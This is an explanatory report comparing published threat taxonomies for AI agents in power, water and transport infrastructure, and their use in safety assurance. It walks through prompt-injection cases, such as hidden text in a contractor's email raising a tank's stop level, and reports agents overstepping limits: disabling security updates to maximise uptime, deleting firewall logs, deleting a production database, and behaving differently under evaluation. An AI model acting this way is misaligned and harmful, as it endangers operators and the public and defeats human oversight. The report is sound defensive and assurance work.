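# Threat Taxonomies for AI Agents in Power, Water and Transport, and Their Use in Safety Assurance

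## AI agents, infrastructure and the work of safety assurance

A threat taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the ways a system can come to harm, through attack or its own failure, into named categories. Government agencies, standards groups and researchers have written several that cover AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and takes actions through tools with some independence. Such agents are beginning to appear in power grids, water systems and transport networks. Safety engineers in these sectors need to know what could go wrong and which protective measures to pay for first, and an existing list of threats seems a natural place to start.

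Much of the reported use of AI in these sectors is still fairly modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes electricity companies using it to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back broader use. Letting an agent change how a machine runs is a bigger step.

### A pump and a circuit breaker

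Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. For example, when a pump fills a town's water tank, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the pump. The PLC compares the reading with set points, which are target values chosen by an engineer (such as starting at three metres and stopping at five), and switches the pump's motor on or off. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. The actuator is the part that moves the physical process, such as a valve, motor or breaker.

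A supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the loop. It collects readings from many sites at fixed intervals, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send new set points back. A human operator watches the tank on a screen and can change the set points or take over by hand. If the screen goes dark, the PLC keeps using the last values it received. If the operator enters eight metres for a tank that is six metres tall, the PLC keeps filling the tank until it overflows, unless a separate float switch cuts the motor.

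A circuit breaker in a substation has the same parts but works on a different timescale. Instruments measure the current on a power line, and a protective relay, itself a small computer, opens the breaker when the current passes a threshold. Most such devices are programmed locally to act without instructions from the control centre, because waiting for them would take too long. The operator does the slower work of opening the breaker so that a crew can repair the line, and closing it again when the crew has left. Railways follow the same pattern. NIST describes a rail supervisory system that stops a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train.

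According to NIST, control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A language model that takes several seconds to answer could therefore choose set points for a water tank, but it is far too slow to run the relay's loop. It could still send the command to close the breaker, because that command comes from a level above the relay and at human speed.

### Where AI sits

Engineers commonly describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the equipment (level 0) up to the corporate office (level 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model to map where AI appears in OT. The table follows that map and adds the pump and the breaker.

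| Purdue level | Pump and breaker | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor, breaker | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC, protective relay | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
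| 3: site-wide supervision | Store of past readings from the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, budgets, email | Language models and agents for office workflows, analysis of combined OT and business data |

According to the agencies, predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast a value or flag an unusual one, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. This map describes practice at the end of 2025 and doesn't restrict either kind of model to those levels, but the agencies advise in the same document that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

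Vendors are already building connections from AI models down to control systems. Inductive Automation, which makes a SCADA platform called Ignition, announced a module that gives AI systems access to live readings, databases and configuration settings through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside software. The company has since offered a limited trial version, which *MCP Module Early Access* presents as a way to connect OT data with external language-model software. These announcements do not show how many utilities have turned on such a link. However, a model running in an office or a distant data centre can have a connection that ends at level 2, and where the connection ends matters more for safety than where the model runs.

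### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and someone has to read the answer and act on it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a model plus tools, external data, memory and a planning process, with privileges that determine what it may do.

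For the water tank, the tools might be one function that fetches the level and another that writes a new set point. The external data might include pump manuals, weather forecasts and emails from contractors. Memory carries results from one step or one day to the next. Planning turns a goal such as "keep the tank above three metres as cheaply as possible" into a series of steps, and permissions determine which of those steps the surrounding software will carry out. An attacker can get in through any of these parts. An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts.

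How much authority an agent has matters greatly. An agent that only analyses might report that a pump is drawing more current than it did last month. One that recommends might propose running the pump more slowly and leave a person to decide. One that acts sends the command itself. CISA similarly distinguishes "passive" from "active" AI systems. Its example of monitoring is a maintenance-forecasting system with read-only access to data, and it suggests putting advice from passive systems through the operator's existing change-approval procedure. It urges caution with active systems because a problem can grow before anyone in the control room notices. ASD's ACSC suggests dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and increasing an agent's independence in stages. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need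 human approval.

A single setting can separate an agent that only monitors equipment from one that can control it. nodeblue-ai publishes an open-source connector between AI agents and Ignition. Once a user links it to a live system, the agent can read current values and history. Writing values and running scripts are off by default, but a single start-up option turns them on. nodeblue-ai warns that these functions can move real equipment. The model is the same in both cases, but an engineer who approved the read-only version has learned little about the version that can write values and run scripts.

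Having a person decide whether to act on an agent's advice helps, but only to a degree. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. An operator who has accepted many sensible suggestions may not check the next one carefully. Read-only access limits what an agent can do on its own, but an operator who believes a wrong analysis can still run a pump incorrectly.

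### Four threats

A threat is a possible cause of harm, which may be an attacker's act or a fault of the AI system itself. Four threats recur in the literature on agents.

- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. A contractor's emailed inspection report could contain a line of white type that directs the agent to raise the tank's stop level to eight metres.
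- Hallucination is a plausible but false output that the model produces without any attacker, as when an agent reports that a repair crew has left a power line although no record supports it.
- Manipulation, in the narrow sense, is steering an agent by false data or persuasion: someone who falsifies the level readings could lead it to keep filling a tank that is already full.
- A supply-chain attack compromises a model, dataset, tool, library or device before it reaches the operator or through its updates, so that after a routine update the tool an agent uses to check breakers might show a closed breaker as open.

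The boundaries between these threats are blurry. ASD's ACSC, for example, uses "manipulate" more broadly and counts prompt injection as one way to do it. The narrower sense is worth keeping because different threats need different safeguards. Stronger passwords don't prevent hallucination, and a filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions might catch those in the contractor's report but can't detect a false water level, which is just a number.

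One threat can also lead to another. In one scenario from the Australian-led guidance, a group of agents runs short of computing resources and begins to hallucinate. Other agents accept the false outputs, and one of them then picks a malicious third-party tool that injects further instructions. An analyst could classify this sequence under at least three of the four names.

### Threats, hazards and risk

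A hazard is a state of the physical system that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. A live power line with a crew working on it is a hazard. An injected instruction in a work order, an invented report that the crew has left, a falsified switch position and a tampered tool can each cause the breaker to close while the crew is still working. A padlock on the breaker's mechanism guards against all of these, and against a tired operator's mistake. In a list arranged by cause, the padlock belongs under every heading, so its value is easy to underestimate under any one of them.

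Causes are still worth studying. Engineers often protect against equipment failure by installing a backup device, since two independent devices seldom fail at the same time. But an attacker can make both fail at once. NIST notes that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack. Someone who considers only hazards may count two separate safeguards even though an intruder could defeat both with one stolen password.

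Safety and security are also distinct. CISA uses "safety" only for physical safety, such as freedom from injury and damage, and "security" for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. The theft of a substation's wiring diagrams is a security failure that may hurt nobody for years. If an AI agent hallucinates that conditions are safe, people can die without any security breach. Security measures can also make a system less safe. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is normal in an office, but it could be disastrous for an operator trying to stop a pump in an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

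Risk combines likelihood, the chance that an event happens, with severity, the size of the harm if it does. For an AI agent, engineers can often work out severity from the plant itself, for example how much water would escape or which streets would lose power. Likelihood is harder to estimate because attackers adapt and because, as ASD's ACSC points out, an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. A measured failure rate also may not hold after the next model update. The agencies recommend that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is often the most practical of the three criteria. For example, stopping a pump for ten minutes is easy to undo.

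But severity is also easy to misjudge, because infrastructures depend on one another and a small failure can lead to a much larger one. NIST describes a case in which a power company loses the microwave link that its supervisory system uses. Without monitoring, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that can reach water treatment works.

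### The assurance engineer's task

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An engineer must record what the system may do and under what conditions, which hazards could follow, which safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harm) address them, and what evidence there is that the safeguards work. Many industries gather this into an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The confidence applies only to the stated use, so confidence in an agent that summarises pump readings no longer holds once the agent is allowed to change them.

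Evidence about agents is hard to obtain. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but an assurance engineer would ask for that record after a near miss. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines. Even good logs would leave a gap in the evidence. ASD's ACSC cautions that language-model agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, so passing a test is weaker evidence for an agent than for a float switch.

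The Australian-led document contains well over a hundred recommended practices, grouped mainly by stage of work (designing, developing, deploying, operating) and not by importance. Even a few of them are hard to implement in operational technology (OT). NIST notes that operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, that equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and that older devices may lack the memory or processing power for added security functions. A safeguard that requires a shutdown may have to wait for the next planned one, however valuable it is. Budgets are a further constraint, because security programmes are usually funded in phases.

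Measures against AI threats also compete with much older needs. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated office systems. A small utility in that condition should probably change its passwords before adding a prompt-injection filter, particularly if its only AI agent drafts letters.

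Falling back on people also costs money. CISA wants a way to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, but manual operation requires trained staff who can sustain it. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Depending on the plant, regular drills might therefore improve safety more than another layer of software.

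Engineers have to rank possible safeguards, and if they don't do so deliberately, habit or sales pressure will set the order. A threat taxonomy could improve the ranking by helping them notice a threat they would have overlooked. It could also lead them to spread their attention evenly across ten categories when one hazard deserves most of the money, or leave them with the same safeguards they would have bought anyway and a longer document. A complete and tidy taxonomy could have any of these effects, so evaluations should test whether sorting threats into categories changes which safeguards engineers choose, and whether the new choices are better.

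## What the general taxonomies contain and how they sort threats

Six general lists of AI threats matter most for an infrastructure engineer. Government agencies wrote three of them, a volunteer security project called OWASP wrote two, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the sixth. They rest on expert judgement, with varying support from reported incidents, so they are better evidence of what their authors worry about than of how often each threat occurs. They also sort threats in very different ways.

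### Lists for infrastructure operators

The oldest of the three government lists dates from April 2024, when the US Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. DHS (2024) sorted threats by the role AI plays in the harm, using three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation. Using a chatbot to plan a break-in at a pumping station belongs in the first category, even if the utility owns no AI. Judging by the category names, prompt injection, falsified data and a tampered tool would be attacks on AI systems, and hallucination would be a failure of design.

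DHS did not rank the three categories. It paired them with a four-part strategy built on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in any organisation. The categories are hard to misread, but they are too broad to help much in choosing between safeguards. For example, a filter for hostile text and a contract clause about software updates would both count as safeguards against "attacks on AI systems".

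CISA led the work on those guidelines, and in December 2025 it published a more detailed list with its partner agencies. CISA names ten risks of AI in operational technology:

- cybersecurity
- data quality
- model drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data
- lack of explainability
- false alarms that overload operators and cause needless downtime
- regulatory compliance
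- dependence on AI
- poor compatibility with existing equipment
- added complexity
- unreliability

Nine of these risks can arise without an attacker. Deliberate attacks mostly fall under the remaining one, cybersecurity, which includes prompt injection as one example. This balance may reflect the document's contributors, who included BP, several technology and security firms, and a number of Australian infrastructure organisations. People who run plants know a good deal about nuisance alarms and manual skills that fade from lack of use, neither of which has its own entry in OWASP's lists.

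CISA calls the list non-exhaustive and doesn't rank it. For each risk, it gives the likely impacts on OT and points to the sections of the guidance that contain mitigations. This helps assurance engineers trace risks to safeguards, but the links are uneven. CISA lists some loss of safety among the impacts of eight of the ten risks, so the impacts do little to separate urgent risks from lesser ones. One of the two exceptions is dependence on AI, even though CISA warns in its description of that risk that operators may miss critical safety information. CISA points to the section on monitoring and oversight for five of the ten risks, which might be a reason to start there, though it does not draw this conclusion.

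The missing links matter more. None of the ten risks points to the section on vendors, where CISA advises operators to demand an inventory of the software components in each product and details of where its AI models come from. Supply-chain attack isn't one of the ten risks either, so an engineer who works from the list alone could miss it altogether. The cybersecurity entry also has no link to the section on failsafes, although a float switch will stop a tank from overflowing whether an intruder or a hallucination caused the problem. (The entry does lead to a section on integration, which includes one line about falling back to conventional automation.)

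CISA's advice against letting language models make safety decisions comes under the last risk, unreliability. The agencies present it as a response to hallucination and other errors, so a specialist who reads only about cybersecurity may miss it. But following the advice also limits what an attacker can achieve, because nobody can trick an agent into making a safety decision it has no authority to make. A compromised agent could still mislead the person who makes the decision.

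### Five categories for agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) deals specifically with agents and sorts threats into five categories. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but they describe its subject as agents in IT environments and refer readers to CISA's document for governance in OT.

- **Privilege**: an agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals or fakes its identity.
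- **Design and configuration**: someone makes an insecure choice while setting the system up, such as checking permissions only once, at start-up.
- **Behaviour**: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structure**: trouble arises from the connections between agents, tools and data.
- **Accountability**: people cannot work out what an agent did or why, or cannot rely on the accuracy of what it tells them.

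These five categories follow more than one sorting principle. Privilege and structure are properties of a system, design is a stage in the system's life, behaviour is what the agent does, and accountability is mostly about what people can find out afterwards. ASD's ACSC doesn't rank them, although it discusses privilege first and calls it a key concern.

The scenarios in the guidance show how much the categories overlap. In the behaviour scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, so the scenario would fit just as well under privilege. The privilege scenario starts with a compromised low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and ends with audit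 records that look legitimate. It could equally illustrate structure or accountability.

The recommended practices are grouped by project stage, so a reader who has found a risk in one of the five categories must search all four stages for remedies. For accountability, the advice on logging appears in the development stage, legal responsibility in deployment, and auditing in operation. The broadest recommendation, which applies regardless of category, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out closing a circuit breaker on a line where people have been working.

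### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for a list of ten serious security risks in web applications. Its generative AI project keeps two similar lists, one for language-model applications and one for agents.

The current language-model list dates from August 2026. OWASP (2026) aims it at developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

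1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more power to act than the application needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation, which includes hallucination
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, in the databases that a model searches for relevant text
10. Improper output handling

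Most of these entries name a weakness in an application or a way to attack it. They are ranked, and the ranking changes between editions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reproduces the 2025 list, in which excessive agency was sixth and unbounded consumption tenth. Improper output handling was fifth in that list and is now last.

That fall may be reasonable for a chatbot on a website. Improper output handling means that other software uses a model's output without adequate checks, and the examples in the 2025 edition are mostly web attacks. But the same failure occurs if a model sets a stop level of eight metres for a six-metre tank and the control software accepts it. In a pumping station this could be the most important of the ten entries, and a water engineer who worked down the list from number one and ran out of money at number five would not get to it.

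OWASP (2026) says the new edition drew on hundreds of experts and on research into thousands of real incidents. These two kinds of evidence can conflict. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an account of the new edition by the security vendor Invicti, prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which existing defences keep the numbers down. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare or if victims seldom recognised it, and each explanation would justify a different budget.

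Prompt injection's first place therefore depends heavily on the judgement that an attacker can try it wherever a model reads untrusted input. Exposure to such attacks varies a lot between deployments, from high for an agent that reads contractors' emails to very low for one that reads only numbers from a level sensor.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. OWASP offers it as a starting point for builders, defenders and decision-makers. The last column of the table below shows what kind of thing each entry names.

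| Entry | What goes wrong | What the entry names |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | Result of an attack |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way | Means of harm |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Enabling condition |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent brings in malicious logic | Point of entry |
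| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Result of an attack |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content in the agent's memory steers later decisions | Component under attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Component under attack |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Effect |
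| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Human weakness |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent works against its purpose | State of the agent |

The launch post explains the choice of the ten entries but not their numbered order. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as responses to real incidents and name a specific case for six. For privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust, they describe a pattern without naming a case. Those four may still turn out to be serious, particularly since systems of many cooperating agents are new, but the post offers less evidence for them.

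Much of the list involves prompt injection. Sotiropoulos illustrates goal hijack with an email whose hidden text makes an office assistant send out private messages. In the code execution example, a web page contains instructions for Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, to download and run a script. In the memory poisoning example, an attacker plants text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. The examples for tool misuse and supply chain also involve crafted text that the agent takes as guidance, so the five attacks differ mainly in what happens next. Classifying them by what happens next would help someone investigating an incident, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to buy a filter for incoming text, because the filter's benefit is spread over five entries.

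Sotiropoulos explains how cascading failures happen in almost the same words he uses for memory poisoning, probably because of a copying error. According to SC Media, OWASP describes a cascading failure as an initial defect that is amplified into harm across a whole system, with signs such as feedback loops that repeatedly trigger unsafe actions. The initial defect could be almost anything else on the list, including poisoned memory.

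Hallucination has no entry of its own, but it appears in Sotiropoulos's examples for two other entries. In the example for cascading failures, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting systems down. In the example for rogue agents, a coding agent from the company Replit invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database. A power company worried about false outputs would have to know to check both entries.

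Sotiropoulos lists banks, regulators, software companies, Airbus and the pest-control firm Rentokil among the organisations that took part in the consultation. He names no power, water or rail operator, but he mentions many other participants without naming them.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, sorts threats by what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point in an attack. Version 2026.07 has 16 of these goals, called tactics, and each tactic has techniques for achieving it. For example, someone who wanted to disrupt a town's water supply might begin by reading published papers about the utility's AI project (reconnaissance). They might then steal a password (credential access), move from the office network to the agent (lateral movement) and tamper with its data (impact). MITRE notes that agents can be valuable targets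 because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

The ATLAS catalogue is large and now has monthly releases. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the October 2025 version. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with member companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and widened the catalogue's coverage of agents. ATLAS is intended for security teams, who can use it to describe attacks in common terms and to rehearse them. The project's first rehearsal scenarios involved prompt injection against company chatbots.

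ATLAS labels techniques by maturity but doesn't rank them by risk. MITRE defines three maturity levels. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and attackers have used a "realized" one in an actual incident. Cunningham and Dotter say users can filter by these labels to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats".

The labels grade the evidence that a technique works, but an engineer also needs to know how much damage it could do. For example, MITRE marks the acquisition of public AI models and datasets as realized, although downloading a public model does no harm by itself. If a technique for making an agent overfill a reservoir had worked only in a university laboratory, it would get the lowest label, and sorting ATLAS by maturity would rank it below the download however much damage it could do.

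ATLAS covers what adversaries do, so it excludes hallucinations that no attacker provoked or exploited. It defines impact in terms of AI systems, data, and business and operational processes, and its examples are of destroying or altering data. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for their contributions. Five are banks and one is Siemens, which makes industrial control equipment, but none is a utility or railway company.

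### The agencies' advice to use OWASP and ATLAS

Both sets of government guidance refer readers to these outside lists for threat modelling, which means working out who or what could harm a system and how. ASD's ACSC recommends up-to-date taxonomies for agents and gives OWASP's generative AI project and ATLAS as examples. CISA advises security teams to include AI-related techniques when they evaluate risk. A team that already uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques, should add the techniques in ATLAS.

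Later in the same document, ASD's ACSC acknowledges a weakness in the lists it recommends. It says that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and ATLAS focus on the vulnerabilities of language models, while industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms, so these sources may not fully capture some attacks unique to agents. An operator who followed the advice on threat modelling could therefore miss some threats specific to agents, which are the subject of the guidance.

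This gap was already narrowing in May 2026. OWASP's list for agents was five months old, but ASD's ACSC names it only among the further resources. ATLAS had added techniques for attacking agents in October 2025, including poisoning an agent's context and changing its configuration. An operator who starts now should use OWASP's agent list alongside the one for language models. However, both OWASP lists and ATLAS come from security specialists and are much less useful for faults that need no attacker.

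When a threat appears in several lists, that is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups that write the lists work together. A NIST specialist sits on the expert review board for OWASP's agent list, OWASP maps its language-model list to ATLAS and to NIST's work, and the agencies recommend both OWASP and ATLAS. Prompt injection appears in almost all of the lists, which reflects a widely shared professional opinion more than several independent findings.

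### Where four threats end up

The next table shows where each document places the four threats from the pump and breaker examples. "Manipulation" here means false data, such as a falsified water level.

| Document | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Manipulation | Supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, 2024 | Attacks on AI | Failures of design | Attacks on AI | Attacks on AI |
| CISA, OT guidance | Cybersecurity | Reliability | Cybersecurity, with some overlap with data quality | No entry; separate advice on vendors |
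| ASD's ACSC, agent guidance | Behaviour; also structure, when a tool sends instructions back | Structure and accountability | Behaviour; also structure, when someone alters messages between agents | Design and configuration; structure |
| OWASP, language models | Prompt injection (1st) | Misinformation (7th) | Data and model poisoning (5th); vector and embedding weaknesses (9th) | Supply chain (4th) |
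| OWASP, agents | Goal hijack; also part of the examples for several other entries | No entry; examples under cascading failures and rogue agents | Memory and context poisoning; inter-agent communication | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| MITRE, ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Outside its scope unless an attacker is involved | Techniques such as context poisoning and crafted adversarial data | Spread over tactics such as initial access, execution and persistence |

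These differences matter mainly when a utility divides the categories among its staff, as it probably would. Suppose a water company does this with CISA's ten risks. The security specialist takes cybersecurity and proposes a filter for hostile text in contractors' reports. The process engineer takes reliability and proposes that the agent show its sources, so that operators can spot a hallucination. Both proposals are sensible, but neither specialist may think to propose a hard limit on the tank's stop level, set in the PLC where the agent can't change it. That limit would protect against both threats, much as the padlock does on the breaker.

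The five categories for agents also overlap. ASD's ACSC discusses hallucination under structure, because false outputs can spread from one agent to the next, and again under accountability, because language models often give a plausible answer when they don't know the right one. If a company made a different person responsible for each category, the person responsible for structure might add checks between agents, while the person responsible for accountability might ask for better records. Each could also assume that the other was dealing with the original error. If the company added up the scores for each category, it would count hallucination twice.

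Counting entries can also make a threat look large or small for reasons unrelated to the physical system. Prompt injection is part of one of the ten entries in CISA's list and plays a part in at least five of the ten in OWASP's list for agents. A company that budgeted by the number of entries involving each threat would spend far more on prompt injection under OWASP's list than under CISA's, even for the same agent connected to the same pump.

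### Overlaps, gaps and effects listed as causes

A single accident could fall into all five of the categories for agents, in which case an engineer would learn little from assigning it to only one. In a hypothetical example, an agent reports that a repair crew has left a power line when it hasn't (accountability, which includes accuracy). A second agent accepts the report without checking it (structure) and decides to restore power early because its goal is to minimise outages (behaviour). It has permission to close the breaker (privilege), and the software checked that permission only once, when the agent started (design and configuration).

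Such overlap can help when an engineer uses a list as a reminder, because repetition gives them several chances to notice the same problem. A scheme with fully separate categories might also leave out whatever did not fit. ASD's ACSC recognises that risks from different categories can combine in unpredictable ways. Partly for this reason, it recommends STPA, a method in which analysts start from the losses an organisation cannot accept and look for the unsafe commands that could cause them. Overlap causes problems when people assign scores, owners or money to the categories as though they were separate.

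A more basic problem is that the taxonomies mix causes with effects. Cascading failure is an effect, and the right safeguard depends on what started it and how the agents are connected. CISA treats regulatory compliance as a risk and lists functional safety among the impacts of that risk. Usually the cause and effect are reversed, because a system that is unsafe or hard to audit will have trouble complying. Missing records, which the agent guidance puts under accountability, make it harder to learn why a breaker closed. That makes a second accident more likely, but the missing records did not cause the first one. All these problems deserve attention, but they call for decisions at different times, and a flat list doesn't show that.

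None of the six documents has a category for the physical state that makes an error dangerous, such as an energised line with people working on it. A general list could hardly include every such state, because the states differ between a substation and a pumping station. But the categories also leave out two questions that apply everywhere: how quickly the harm would follow, and whether anyone could undo the action. ASD's ACSC asks about reversibility in its recommended practices, but not in its risk categories. CISA discusses timing as a challenge of integration. As a result, a false water level that leads an agent to fill a tank slowly while an operator watches gets the same label as a false switch position that leads it to close a breaker at once.

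The lists also change faster than the equipment. Guidance from ASD's ACSC cites OWASP's 2025 list for language models, which OWASP replaced three months after the guidance appeared. An assurance case that gave a safeguard low priority because the 2025 list ranked excessive agency only sixth would have needed review in August, although nothing at the plant had changed. Engineers who rely on any of these lists should record the edition they used and justify each priority with reasons that don't depend on the numbering.

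## How the same threats differ in power, water and transport

The general lists use the same label for a false reading that endangers a substation crew within a second and one that makes a water tank overflow after three hours. Documents written for a single sector could add the missing detail. Power has several lists of AI threats, but water appears to have none of its own. Transport has strict rules for proving that equipment is safe, but much less guidance on how an AI agent might fail or be attacked.

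### Power

Harm in a power grid can develop faster than anyone can react. After a tree falls on a line, a relay and breaker cut the current in roughly a tenth of a second. But an overloaded line may take many minutes to overheat, and a bad demand forecast may only matter the next day, when too few generators are ready. The warning signs can also be small. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event on a 60-hertz grid. A model that treats such a small drop as noise would miss the event.

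The grid has no single safe state. Opening a breaker protects a repair crew, but it also cuts off customers and pushes current onto other lines, which may then overload. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary outage is better than a death or a wildfire, and they cite Californian utilities that deliberately cut power in dry, windy weather. But engineers still have to decide beforehand, for each line, which failure would be worse, because they can't program an agent to switch a line off whenever it is unsure.

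People can still do many power grid tasks by hand. Crews can operate switches in the field, and workers check many safety-critical steps in person, such as locking and tagging a breaker before a repair. Staff can locate a fault without software, though more slowly. But nobody can match generation to demand across a whole region, second by second, without automatic control.

In most documented uses in the power sector, AI does not control equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers forecasting and real-time recommendations to control-room staff. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's tool for interpreting alarms, which runs on an on-premise model. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private language model that Dairyland Power Cooperative built and now offers to other rural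 electricity cooperatives. One use links it to augmented-reality glasses worn by field inspectors.

### Threat lists for the grid

In April 2024, the US Department of Energy published an early list of AI risks in four categories: unintentional failures of AI, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. According to CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the department was responding to an executive order that told the agency in charge of each infrastructure sector to assess AI risks in that sector. The categories are close to the three that DHS published the same month, with supply chain split off as a fourth. Their names are not specific to electricity and would suit a water company just as well.

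President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the list is now mostly of historical interest. The Department of Energy's current programme is AI-FORTS, which *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes as a way to "drive innovation in AI for energy security".

An academic list is slightly older. Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems*, named four threats:

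- **Privacy invasion**: an attacker questions the model to learn about the grid's operating data, control strategies or security.
- **Deteriorated performance**: someone corrupts the training data or the model's internal parameters.
- **Semantic divergence**: someone alters a question or an answer, so that an operator who asks for the current load gets a historical figure.
- **Denial of service**: a flood of requests, or a few very demanding ones, makes the model unavailable when operators need it.

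Ruan and colleagues identified these threats by reasoning and ran no experiments. Their most useful point is that one threat can enable another. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the grid's current state to falsify measurements unnoticed, and this has long been a barrier. A language model that answers questions about operating data could remove that barrier. The list is also dated. Ruan and colleagues assume a model that only advises people, whereas an agent that controls equipment could itself act on the altered question. They also don't mention prompt injection or hallucination by name.

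In 2025, Stewart and colleagues ranked grid uses of AI by the harm a failure could do. They imagined the ten entries in a 2023 OWASP list happening to various uses, then judged the consequences by criteria that included the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, and whether staff could still understand the system. In their worked example, predictive maintenance ranks lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest.

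Falsified data threatens all three of these uses. In maintenance, it leads to a repair that comes too early or not at all, while in autonomous control it could split the grid. The ranking therefore depends far more on how much authority the AI has than on the name of the attack.

Stewart and colleagues also used the same criteria to rate the consequences of doing without AI. They rated the consequences of having no autonomous grid control as only moderate, so in their judgement a compromised autonomous controller would be worse than none. They rated the consequences of doing without AI for fault detection as high, which makes a better case for adopting it. These ratings are expert opinion, and the researchers warn that a use ranked moderate at one utility could be high at another.

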